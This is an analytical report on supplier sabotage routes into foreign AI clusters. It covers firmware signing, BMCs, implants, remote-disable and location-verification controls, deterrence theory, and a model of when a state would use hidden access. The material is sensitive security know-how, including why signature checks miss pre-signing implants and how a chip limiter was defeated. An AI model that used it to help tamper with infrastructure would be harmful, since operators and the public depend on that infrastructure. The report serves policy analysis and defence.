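# Hardware, Firmware and Vendor Channels as Sabotage Routes into Foreign AI Clusters

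## The parts of an AI cluster and who can reach them after the sale

An AI cluster is thousands of accelerators on one fast network, which its operator runs as a single machine to train or serve AI models. Accelerators are chips for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia GPUs or Huawei Ascends. They depend on servers, network equipment, power gear and cooling, and no country makes all of these parts for itself. American data centres rely on Chinese circuit boards and optical parts, while many Chinese clusters run on American accelerators, or on Huawei chips containing Taiwanese and Korean silicon. The United States and China treat AI as a contest, so each has reason to ask whether the other could use a supplier to stop, slow or corrupt its training runs. Some theorists expect rivals to deter one another by threatening this kind of sabotage.

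Suppliers keep some access to a cluster after delivery. Most parts of a cluster run firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it and controls it beneath the operating system, and suppliers issue new versions for years. A vendor channel is any access a supplier keeps after the sale, such as updates, remote monitoring, licences, spare parts or service visits. Ordinary companies seldom need to worry about hostile hardware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that the worry is reasonable between states, because a buyer has to trust every firm along the chip supply chain and states have the means to subvert one of them. Buyers often cannot list those firms. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply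 chain, though only 18 people answered the survey.

### From the accelerator to the cooling system

Nvidia's Blackwell rack is a convenient example because the company publishes its firmware inventory. Nvidia describes a liquid-cooled design that joins 72 GPUs to 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Each GPU holds several small control processors besides its arithmetic units. One of them, the Foundation Security Processor, starts from read-only memory as soon as the chip has power, and no other firmware runs until it has finished its checks, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The firmware that passes then loads the software of another controller, the GPU System Processor. That controller handles start-up and resource management, according to Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.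 The GPU's owner can run any program on it but cannot replace this lower layer with a different version.

The accelerators sit on server boards. Nearly all circuit boards for AI hardware, including Nvidia's, come from China, according to EMSNow's *Hidden beneath AI chips, Chinese-made circuit boards raise national security concerns*. One maker is Victory Giant of Huizhou, whose key customer is Nvidia, according to Bloomberg's *Victory Giant Tops Asia Stocks as Nvidia Link Fuels 600% Surge* (2025). A bare board runs no firmware, so the concern is an extra or altered component.

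Each server board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets operators power, monitor and reinstall the server remotely. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes that the controller works even when the server is shut down. The NSA (2023), which wrote guidance on these controllers with CISA, calls their firmware "highly privileged" and warns that an intruder could use it to disable security features, manipulate data on attached drives and spread disruptive instructions across a network. Taiwan's Aspeed held 70% of the world market for BMC chips in late 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). It chose the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make its newest BMC chip (Taipei Times, 2025). The number of BMC chips in a rack had risen to 120 by May 2026, according to a headline in DIGITIMES's *News tagged BMC*. The firmware often comes from another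 company, such as the American firm AMI, so a chip designer, a firmware author and a server brand may all contribute to one controller.

A network card connects the server to the cluster network and has its own processor and firmware. Switches pass traffic between servers and are also computers. Nvidia's software inventory for the GB200 rack lists the switches' operating system, start-up firmware, BMC firmware and code for programmable logic chips.

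Optical modules plug into the ends of fibre cables and convert electrical signals into light and back. Chinese firms dominate the market, and two of them, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, hold over 60% of the segment for modules of 800 gigabits per second and above, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026). TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) lists firmware among the things Chinese makers would have to separate from their domestic operations to satisfy American regulators. But Chinese makers also depend on American and Japanese suppliers for their signal-processing chips and best lasers, Caixin Global reports. Innolight sells to Google, Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026).

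An AI cluster also depends on power and cooling equipment. Zhou reported in Hong Kong's *The Standard* that American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025, and that China supplies over 40% of American battery imports. A transformer is mostly iron and copper, so its maker has leverage mainly through deliveries and spare parts. Power supplies, battery systems and cooling units, however, contain controllers with their own firmware. In *Power Surge* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treats Chinese power equipment as both a trade dependency and a cybersecurity risk.

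An AI cluster contains many kinds of firmware. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers a single GPU server, has separate chapters for the BMC, the start-up firmware, the drives, the power supplies, the internal switches and two makes of network card, among other parts.

### Signed updates and the power of the signing key

A signed update is new firmware or software that a device accepts only if it carries the vendor's cryptographic signature. To make one, the vendor computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint *h* that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The vendor then combines *h* with a secret number *d*, the private key. In RSA, the system Nvidia uses when a recent GPU starts, the signature is, leaving out some padding,

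*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where *n* is a public number about 3,000 bits long. The device computes the hash of the file for itself and checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* gives the same *h*, where *e* is also public. Anyone can run that check, but only someone who knows *d* can produce a signature that passes. The device must also be sure that the public key really is the vendor's, which is why designers anchor the process in something the buyer cannot rewrite, such as read-only memory or fuses in the silicon.

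The buyer therefore cannot write firmware for the device or commission another firm to do so. Whoever holds the private key, whether the vendor or a thief with a copy, can produce firmware that every unit of that model will accept for as long as the device is in service. A government that could compel the vendor to sign firmware would have the same power.

The operator still has to install the firmware. In Nvidia's instructions for its GB200 and GB300 racks, the operator obtains the packages (several with "prod-signed" in their file names), copies them to a management server, does a dry run, installs them and cuts the power to each tray before restarting it. This procedure gives Nvidia no way to push firmware into a rack unasked. A hostile update would need an operator who trusts it or a separate way in, such as the BMC. Resellers can also be involved in updates. Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware*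 gives the Chinese company's own steps for updating Nvidia parts in its servers. The integrated tool in Nvidia's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* requires a registered Nvidia licence, so operators who use it also depend on Nvidia for licensing.

An operator who distrusts updates can refuse them, but this leaves known flaws unpatched. Once installed, an update may be impossible to reverse. For users of Nvidia's Secure AI features, the company's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out returning to older Hopper firmware after a certain version. Vendors have good reason to block downgrades, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old version with known flaws, but this would also make a bad update harder to undo.

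Attestation, a device's signed statement of its identity and of the firmware it is running, helps with part of the problem. Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU uses keys derived from it to sign a report of its firmware and settings. Gu and colleagues explain that checking the firmware's signature is not enough, because authentic firmware may still have vulnerabilities or Nvidia may have revoked it. The report lets a customer detect old versions and unsafe settings. Attestation is much less useful to a customer who distrusts Nvidia, because the certificates behind the keys lead back to an authority that Nvidia itself runs. A buyer in a rival state wants to know whether Nvidia has put anything malicious in the firmware, but attestation can only establish that the firmware is Nvidia's. Attestation can also raise false alarms, because diagnostics before a repair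 can permanently switch off faulty memory channels in a GPU, and older drivers then report a failed attestation on a chip that Nvidia considers healthy.

### Flaws, implants and documented controls

In public debate, "backdoor" refers to three things with different origins. The first is an accidental flaw, a mistake in design or code. Such flaws are common. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware-trust technologies, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They can also be severe. An error in AMI's BMC firmware, which HPE, ASUS and ASRock use, let attackers take complete control of servers without logging in, and CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. A state could exploit a flaw like this without the supplier's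 help, and the flaw is not evidence that the supplier meant harm.

An implant is a hidden change to hardware or firmware, made to give an outsider access or control. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of security in robots and similar machines, describes dormant backdoors installed in firmware before the product ships. Signature checks do little to stop an implant added before the vendor signs the firmware, because the device will accept it as genuine. A careful saboteur could also make an implant look like an ordinary programming error, and an investigator who found it might never learn whether it was deliberate.

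The remaining category is documented controls, which the vendor describes openly. Recent Nvidia GPUs have settings, called "knobs" in the Linux kernel documentation, that switch memory error correction or links between GPUs on and off without new firmware. More contentious controls include remote disable, which can stop or limit a device after the sale, and location verification. The latter checks where a chip is, for example by measuring the delay of its signed replies to known servers. Schneier (2025) reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's cyber regulator raised "serious security issues" with Nvidia on 31 July 2025, naming location tracking and remote shutdown.

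A control can do harm even if it is openly documented. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits throughout an AI chip that would block its work without a valid licence, and the proposal's security goals include preventing anyone from turning those circuits against legitimate users or using them to manipulate computations. A documented control is still easier to prove than a hidden implant, because a manual can show that the control exists, while proving an implant takes forensic work.

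### Stopping, slowing and corrupting

The effect of sabotage depends on which part is attacked. Stopping a training run is the simplest aim and the most visible, and a saboteur can do it through almost any essential component, including a power supply. The operator can usually restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training run, once the machines work again. Such an attack also tends to work only once, because the operator will look for the cause and, on finding it, close off the saboteur's access.

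Slowing a run is less conspicuous. Accelerators that run below their rated speed, or network links that drop and resend traffic, delay the run without an obvious cause, and some of this happens anyway in a machine with thousands of parts. Corrupting a result is hardest, because the attacker has to reach a part that handles the numbers or the training software and change values without triggering an error. Faulty hardware sometimes changes values this way by accident, which engineers call silent data corruption.

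Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers increasingly want to slow AI systems or make models less accurate rather than just steal data. Both work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They rely on academic work for their discussion of malicious circuits in GPUs and describe no real incident of this kind.

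### Who stands at each point

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes how attackers can tamper with electronic devices in general at any stage from design to routine updates. Malicious firmware introduced at any of these stages can survive a factory reset. The danger during shipment is interdiction, in which someone intercepts the goods and alters them before they reach the buyer.

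The companies that supply parts for Chinese clusters are changing. The research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Epoch AI expects the newer Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. On the American side, server assembly is also shifting, though less dramatically. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), writing for the market analysts IDC, found that contract manufacturers selling directly to cloud companies took 50.2% of world server revenue in early 2026, down from 64.1% a year earlier, and that branded server makers gained the difference.

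| Point of access | American cluster | Chinese cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American chip firms; Aspeed for most BMC chips; Chinese firms for many optical modules | Huawei for Ascend; Nvidia where the accelerators are American; American and Japanese firms for chips inside optical modules |
| Fabrication | TSMC; memory makers such as Micron | SMIC increasingly for Ascend; TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix for parts of the 910C; TSMC for Nvidia chips |
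| Assembly | Chinese makers of circuit boards and optical modules; contract and branded server makers | Mostly Chinese firms for Ascend systems; Nvidia's international suppliers for its boards |
| Shipment | Carriers, warehouses and customs services between Asia and the United States | Mostly domestic carriers for Ascend systems; foreign carriers and resellers for Nvidia hardware |
| Update | Nvidia, the server brand, BMC firmware authors, makers of optical and power equipment | Huawei; Nvidia and the server brand for American accelerators |
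| Servicing | The same firms and their contractors, with Chinese suppliers for some power equipment | Huawei and local integrators; Nvidia's resellers for American parts |

China and the United States can reach different parts of each other's clusters. Chinese suppliers to American clusters are strongest in boards, optics and power, where tampering would most plausibly stop or slow a run, but they don't hold the signing keys for American accelerators. Nvidia holds the keys for every GPU it has sold into China, which in principle gives the United States a route to all three effects there. Most of that route is unavailable if the cluster uses Huawei's Ascend chips. TSMC's dies in older Huawei chips offer a weaker route, since a foundry that wanted to sabotage them would have had to alter another company's design before delivery, and the teardown reported no such change.

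### Kinds of evidence

Evidence of possible access is far from proof of sabotage, and the sources on this subject differ in what they can show. Theory can explain why a state might want to sabotage a rival. Patents and manuals show that a company has designed or built a function, but not that anyone has abused it. Laboratory work can prove that a class of attack succeeds on a particular device, usually starting from access that a foreign intelligence service would first have to gain. Confirmed cases, with technical traces that independent investigators have examined, are the best guide to what states actually do. Measurements of ordinary failures show the normal faults among which an operator would have to notice an attack.

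Inspection trials show what a buyer can find, but a clean result may only mean that the inspectors missed something. Anonymous reports are only as reliable as their sources, whose access and motives readers cannot check. An official accusation comes from a party to the dispute and becomes more credible only if technical detail is published. Government bans are even weaker evidence because they can reflect secret intelligence, general caution or trade policy, and outsiders can hardly tell which.

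## When theory says a state would use a supplier for sabotage

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states will sabotage one another's AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such a system alone could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one could endanger them all, so rivals would have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that the AI powers are already in it.

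The theory relies heavily on covert sabotage. Its ladder of escalation starts with spying and ends with missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. On the rung above spying, insiders tamper with training data, chip factories or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), while hackers degrade a training run so subtly that the finished model just performs worse than expected. Cyberattacks could also make GPUs fail more often, or disrupt the software that copes with faulty ones. Open attacks on cooling and power are higher on the ladder. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, and according to the theory, this would hide many cyberattacks and limit the diplomatic fallout.

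The theory mostly treats saboteurs as insiders and hackers, but a supplier could also carry out sabotage. Operators willingly install a supplier's signed updates, and the supplier knows how its parts normally fail, so it could make sabotage look like an ordinary fault. A state would choose this route if it were cheaper or harder to detect than bribing an employee or breaking into a network.

Before sabotaging a rival's project, a state has to know how far the project has come. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that it can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that cost far less to develop than its American counterparts. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond, or in one of many scattered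 laboratories. The spying itself could provoke a crisis, particularly if a state used what it learned to catch up. Arnold also worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and sabotage it by mistake, or might miss a real advance. Suppliers would help only a little, because they know roughly how many accelerators they have sold, and Arnold considers chip counts insufficient evidence.

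Sabotage may also fail. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear strike is almost certain to do terrible damage, whereas a cyberattack may achieve little. The victim can rebuild a data centre or move the training run to another one. A state that doubts its own sabotage cannot threaten it convincingly. It must also fear retaliation, since the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The Stuxnet worm, a precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, supports some of this doubt. It disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, yet Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, put the delay at about six months and note that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months.

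Supplier access would answer the objection that an operator can move a training run to another data centre, but only if that data centre uses the same accelerators with the same compromised firmware. It would not answer the objection about rebuilding, because an operator that identifies the cause can restart from a checkpoint if it has clean machines.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, in which the victim must know who attacked in order to retaliate. They say MAIM relies on preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, a state may hesitate to start a project that it expects to lose, even if it could never prove who sabotaged it. They accept that poor visibility is dangerous but attribute the danger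 to the race for superintelligence itself. They also expect the critical phase, in which AI conducts AI research without people, to last months or years, which would leave time to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The objection is that if a state would lose its AI programme either to sabotage or by giving in to the threat, it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival could still gradually raise the pressure, steer the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on protection.

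The point about attribution is persuasive, and it favours using suppliers, because their involvement would be hard to prove. The reply on reliability is weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a powerful state could cut off the flow of leading AI hardware for a long time, perhaps years, because the hardware's supply chains break easily. But blocking a delivery is different from corrupting a machine that is already running, so their claim is weak evidence about whether covert sabotage would succeed.

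Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that mutual sabotage keeps the peace only while rivals can see one another's projects and interfere with them. Security must therefore keep out terrorists while still letting in a foreign state. A cluster full of a rival's hardware would meet that requirement better than one built with domestic hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden their data centres against attack. Replacing imported accelerators with domestic ones would have some of the same effect as hardening, even if the buyer's motive was commercial.

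### Chokepoints and surveillance

MAIM gives a state a motive for sabotage, but most states have no supplier through which to attempt it. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why a few do. In their account, networks connect organizations such as banks and companies through ties such as payments and deliveries. New members tend to connect to organizations that already have many ties, because a larger service is more useful or cheaper to run, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them for coercion, which Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence.

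A state can use a hub in two ways. It can cut a rival off from the hub or penalise it for using the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information that passes through the hub, which is the surveillance effect, or what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Both require physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can make its owners obey. If several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. Both effects are weak where users can easily go elsewhere, so Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell without any shared infrastructure.

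Farrell and Newman's two main cases, SWIFT and the internet, show why the conditions matter. SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels, carries payment messages for about 11,000 financial institutions. If the United States and its European allies agree, they can use it both to monitor others and to shut them out. The United States doesn't need its allies' agreement to make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off when Farrell and Newman were writing.

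AI chips fit the theory well. Nvidia is under American jurisdiction, and refusing an export licence is an ordinary legal act, so the United States can use the chokepoint effect on its own as long as buyers have no good substitute. Chipmaking machines require more coordination. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so the United States needs the Dutch government's cooperation to withhold them. The surveillance effect would come from what suppliers learn after delivery through service visits, licence checks, remote monitoring or location verification. A government would need legal power to demand that information, or a company willing to volunteer it. Ordering a company to sign hostile firmware would be a much larger demand than requiring it to withhold exports or share information.

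China's position is almost the reverse. It easily meets the institutional condition because, according to Arnold, leading Chinese firms must assist their government at any time. But it has less control over the hubs. Fast optical modules are its strongest hub, while American operators can buy much of their power and cooling equipment elsewhere, though more slowly and at a higher price.

The theory covers sabotage itself in less detail. Farrell and Newman include exploiting vulnerabilities among the uses of a hub, but the two effects they describe are surveillance and denial of access. An embargo leaves the chips already in a cluster running, while a supplier might be able to sabotage them through a vendor channel. Embargoes and sabotage also interfere with each other. An embargo gives the target a strong reason to find other suppliers, and every replacement reduces the number of machines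 the old supplier can reach. In a precedent Farrell and Newman describe, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications infrastructure before the First World War and planned to use it against its enemies, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

The two authors later widened the argument in a collection of case studies and in a book for general readers, *Underground Empire* (2023) (The Japan Times, 2025). Drezner's introduction to the collection, *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), defines the concept by its purpose, "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". An embargo can provide that advantage because the target knows about it, whereas secret access to a rival's cluster provides none while it stays secret.

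### Why secret access makes a poor threat

A state that threatens a cyberattack faces what Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call the cyber commitment problem. The attack depends on a weakness that the target has not noticed. If the attacker describes the weakness in enough detail to be believed, the target can fix it, but a vaguer threat sounds like a bluff. A nuclear power can show off its missiles because an enemy who knows about them still cannot stop them all. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, applies the same reasoning to back doors and to any other secret, costly way into a target's system.

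Supplier access may be a partial exception. Gartzke and Lindsay raise the possibility that a target could not remove an implant from hard-to-reach hardware in time, so the attacker could reveal it and still have a threat for a while. This is more plausible for AI clusters than for ordinary software, because flaws are usually fixed with a patch that only the vendor can sign, and here the vendor would be the suspect. The buyer can block an implant that waits for a signal by refusing further updates and disconnecting management controllers from outside networks. If the implant needs no signal, the buyer may have to replace the hardware, and replacing thousands of accelerators takes much longer than installing a patch.

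States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) finds that they are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the adversary may struggle to counter it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives Cold War examples. The United States apparently kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military command, because it was valuable and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published intercepts of Soviet air defence communications. It had other ways of listening, and changing the Soviet system would have been slow and expensive.

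On this reasoning, a state would conceal an implant in accelerator firmware, because the implant would be hard to replace and might be useless once the operator knew where to look. The state could be much more open about a rival's dependence on its chips, spare parts or licences, because the rival already knows about that dependence and cannot end it quickly.

A middle course is to show the effect and hide the method. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of their work, recommends such partial disclosure and warns that secret weapons may perform badly because nobody has practised with them. A state working through a supplier could rehearse on identical hardware at home, though not on the rival's own software and network. Demonstrating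 the effect would be harder, because an operator who sees hardware faults every week would not take a day-long slowdown as proof of sabotage. If the saboteur claims responsibility, the operator will start looking for the cause.

MAIM can withstand some of this because a rival only has to believe that sabotage is possible, not know how it would happen. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a general reputation for cyber skill may discourage serious challenges. But a general fear of foreign hardware also gives the rival a reason to remove that hardware.

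### When to use the access

If secret access is better used than threatened, the remaining decision is when. Axelrod and Iliev treat this as a choice that a state faces afresh in each period, for example each year. Using the access may destroy it, but so may waiting, because the target could find the weakness by chance or replace the system. Their model has five main quantities:

- *s*, the stakes: what the state would gain by using the access this year. It knows the current stakes but only the likelihood of different stakes in future.
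- *S*, stealth: the chance that the access will still work next year if the state uses it now.
- *P*, persistence: the chance that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone.
- *w*, the discount: what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. The authors use 0.9.
- *V*, the value of holding the access, counting all its possible future uses.

Using the access now brings *s*, plus the discounted chance of having it again next year, for a total of *s* + *wSV*. Waiting brings *wPV*. The state should therefore use the access when

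*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is a threshold, *T*. Since *V* depends on how the state will behave in future, the model has to solve for both together. Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach *T* in a given year, and *G* the average stakes in the years when they do. Then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

which rearranges to

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. High persistence raises the threshold, because a state that expects to keep its access can wait for a better occasion. High stealth lowers it, because a state loses little by using access that will probably survive the use.

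Suppose, for example, that the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, *w* is 0.9, and any use exposes the access completely, so *S* = 0. The value then simplifies to *V* = (1 + *T*²)/2, and the threshold solves *T* = *wP*(1 + *T*²)/2.

| Persistence *P* | Threshold *T* | Value *V* | Chance of use in a year while access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 86% |

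A state that is almost sure to keep its access waits for fairly high stakes before using it, while one that expects to lose it soon will use it for almost anything. A target that replaces imported hardware therefore lowers the stakes at which a state would use its access now. This applies equally to China as it moves to domestic accelerators and to Western countries as they remove Chinese equipment.

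Nobody has published estimates of *S* or *P* for a vendor channel, so the numbers show only the direction of the effect. The closest figures in Axelrod and Iliev concern software. Over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the vulnerabilities found in two popular browsers, which suggests that an unused flaw can last a long time. Attacks using previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average.

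Replacement can also weaken the incentive for sabotage. A buyer usually changes its hardware gradually, so the old supplier reaches a shrinking share of its computing power, and the state gains less from immediate sabotage as well as from waiting. The pressure to act is greatest at the start, when the buyer has announced the change but most of the foreign machines are still doing important work.

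Axelrod and Iliev argue that a few events in international affairs matter far more than the rest, which makes waiting more attractive. If a die roll sets each year's stakes, with *P* = 0.99, *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0, a state should act on a 5 or a 6 when the faces are worth 1 to 6, but wait for the 32 when they are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A government that believed in MAIM would see a rival's approach to superintelligence as such an event and would try to save its best access for it. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens while the stakes are low. The absence of known supplier sabotage against AI clusters is less reassuring than it seems, though it is also what one would expect if no state had such access.

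### One-shot value and the cost in trust

The table assumes that a state can use its access only once, because the access is then found and closed. The nearest case in Axelrod and Iliev involves a supplier country rather than a back door. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of world exports of the rare earths that electronics manufacturers need, abruptly stopped shipping them. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded in 2014 that China had wasted on a minor dispute a form of pressure that it could not use again. But China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, with serious effects on foreign manufacturers. Buyers had known about the danger for fifteen years but still depended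 on Chinese supplies, mainly because they were cheap and alternatives took years to build.

Vendors with hidden access have also stayed in business after coming under suspicion. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970 and used its products to read other governments' messages. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, yet the company remained in business until 2018, and journalists exposed its ownership only in 2020. The case understates the risk to a saboteur, because a cipher machine that leaks messages appears to work normally, while a cluster that keeps failing invites investigation. Crypto AG's customers also had no public proof of the spying while the company was operating.

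Both cases suggest assessing the implant separately from the vendor. An implant probably works only once if its effects are conspicuous. The vendor may keep its position if customers have no other supplier, and could then add another implant in a later update. Poor security at the target also helps an attacker continue after discovery. Axelrod and Iliev note that investigators often discovered Chinese cyber espionage, but that it continued because many victims did not fix known weaknesses. An AI developer that had lost an important training run to sabotage would probably be more careful than those victims.

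The basic model leaves out the harm to the attacker if the sabotage is discovered. Axelrod and Iliev say that a full estimate of the gains and losses should include political effects and greater vigilance by the target, but they leave that estimate to later research. For a state using a supplier, the largest loss might be commercial. A vendor's customers everywhere rely on the same signing keys, so if one malicious update were discovered in China, buyers in allied countries would have reason to doubt their own updates. The government might underestimate this loss because the vendor would bear most of the lost sales while the government took the strategic gain.

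Suppose that the risk of exposure adds an expected loss of 0.3 to each use, on the same scale as the stakes. The threshold for using durable access then rises from 0.61 to 0.69, while the threshold for using access that is about to disappear rises from 0.14 to 0.37. The risk of exposure therefore restrains a state most when it is about to lose access and would otherwise hurry to use it. A government that valued its companies' reputation highly enough might let its access expire unused.

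How much political damage the state would suffer is uncertain. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, drawing on research with Tyler Moore, argued that states conduct cyber operations in public view and suffer little blowback. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, rejects that argument. They disagree about cyber operations in general, but a government that corrupted its own country's exports would risk more than one that broke into a foreign network.

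The model also leaves out retaliation, because only one side acts in it. Joseph Nye argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to launch attacks that would also hurt themselves. Farrell and Newman describe his view, though they dispute the broader claim that interdependence makes states equally vulnerable. Entanglement does restrain the United States and China, but unevenly. China could respond to sabotage of its accelerators by tampering with the boards, optical modules and power equipment in American data centres, or by withholding rare earths. As each country replaces the other's hardware, its rival has fewer ways to sabotage it, so it also has less to lose by sabotaging its rival.

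## What chipmakers' documents say they can track, limit or switch off

A supplier with openly documented controls can put pressure on a rival's AI cluster without secret access. Product documents, bill texts and design papers show that, as of December 2026, Nvidia can track some of its accelerators abroad and chip companies can withhold features that need a licence. AI chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence remain a proposal.

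### Limits on working chips

Nvidia has sold graphics cards designed to slow down when used for cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, when miners were buying up cards meant for video games, the company announced a limiter for its GeForce RTX 3060. The card's driver, the software through which an operating system controls it, detected the pattern of computation used to mine Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. A month later, Nvidia released a test driver containing code meant for internal use, which switched the limiter off on some machines. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. Later cards had a new limiter, which the mining company NiceHash defeated with software it released in May 2022.

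The vendor's signature stopped protecting the limiter when the vendor released the wrong file. A limiter would also be harder to target at huge AI training runs than at Ethereum mining, because few other programs resemble mining, whereas a huge training run uses much the same arithmetic as many small ones. But a state that wanted to slow a whole cluster could reduce the speed of every chip without distinguishing large runs from small ones.

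Licences are a more ordinary kind of control. Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among several virtual machines runs normally for a short time without a licence, then slows down sharply. Large training runs usually use whole GPUs, so they do not need this software. Intel has sold server processors with some functions switched off. Buyers could activate these functions by paying for a signed code that worked only on that processor, so a chip can check a licence specific to it. But buying an extra function once does not make the rest of the processor depend on Intel.

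### Locating a chip by delay

Location verification by delay relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its own private key, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server is therefore at most

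*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km

Suppose a Malaysian company has bought the chip and the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there over fibre would take almost 20 milliseconds. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server, which rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, it shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, which includes all of Malaysia and much of China.

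The method gives only a maximum distance. Indirect cables, busy networks and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the result, so an honest customer's chip can appear much farther away than it is. A smuggler can add delay but can remove little of it. Radio and laser signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a safer calculation would allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. In the Singapore example, this would lower the threshold for ruling out Hainan to about 13 milliseconds.

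It is harder to tell which side of a border a chip is on when the border is close to the server. Taipei is about 250 km from Fuzhou in mainland China and about 300 km from Kaohsiung in southern Taiwan. A server in Taipei could not distinguish a chip in Kaohsiung from one in Fuzhou by delay alone. A second server in Kaohsiung could, so accuracy depends on having trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

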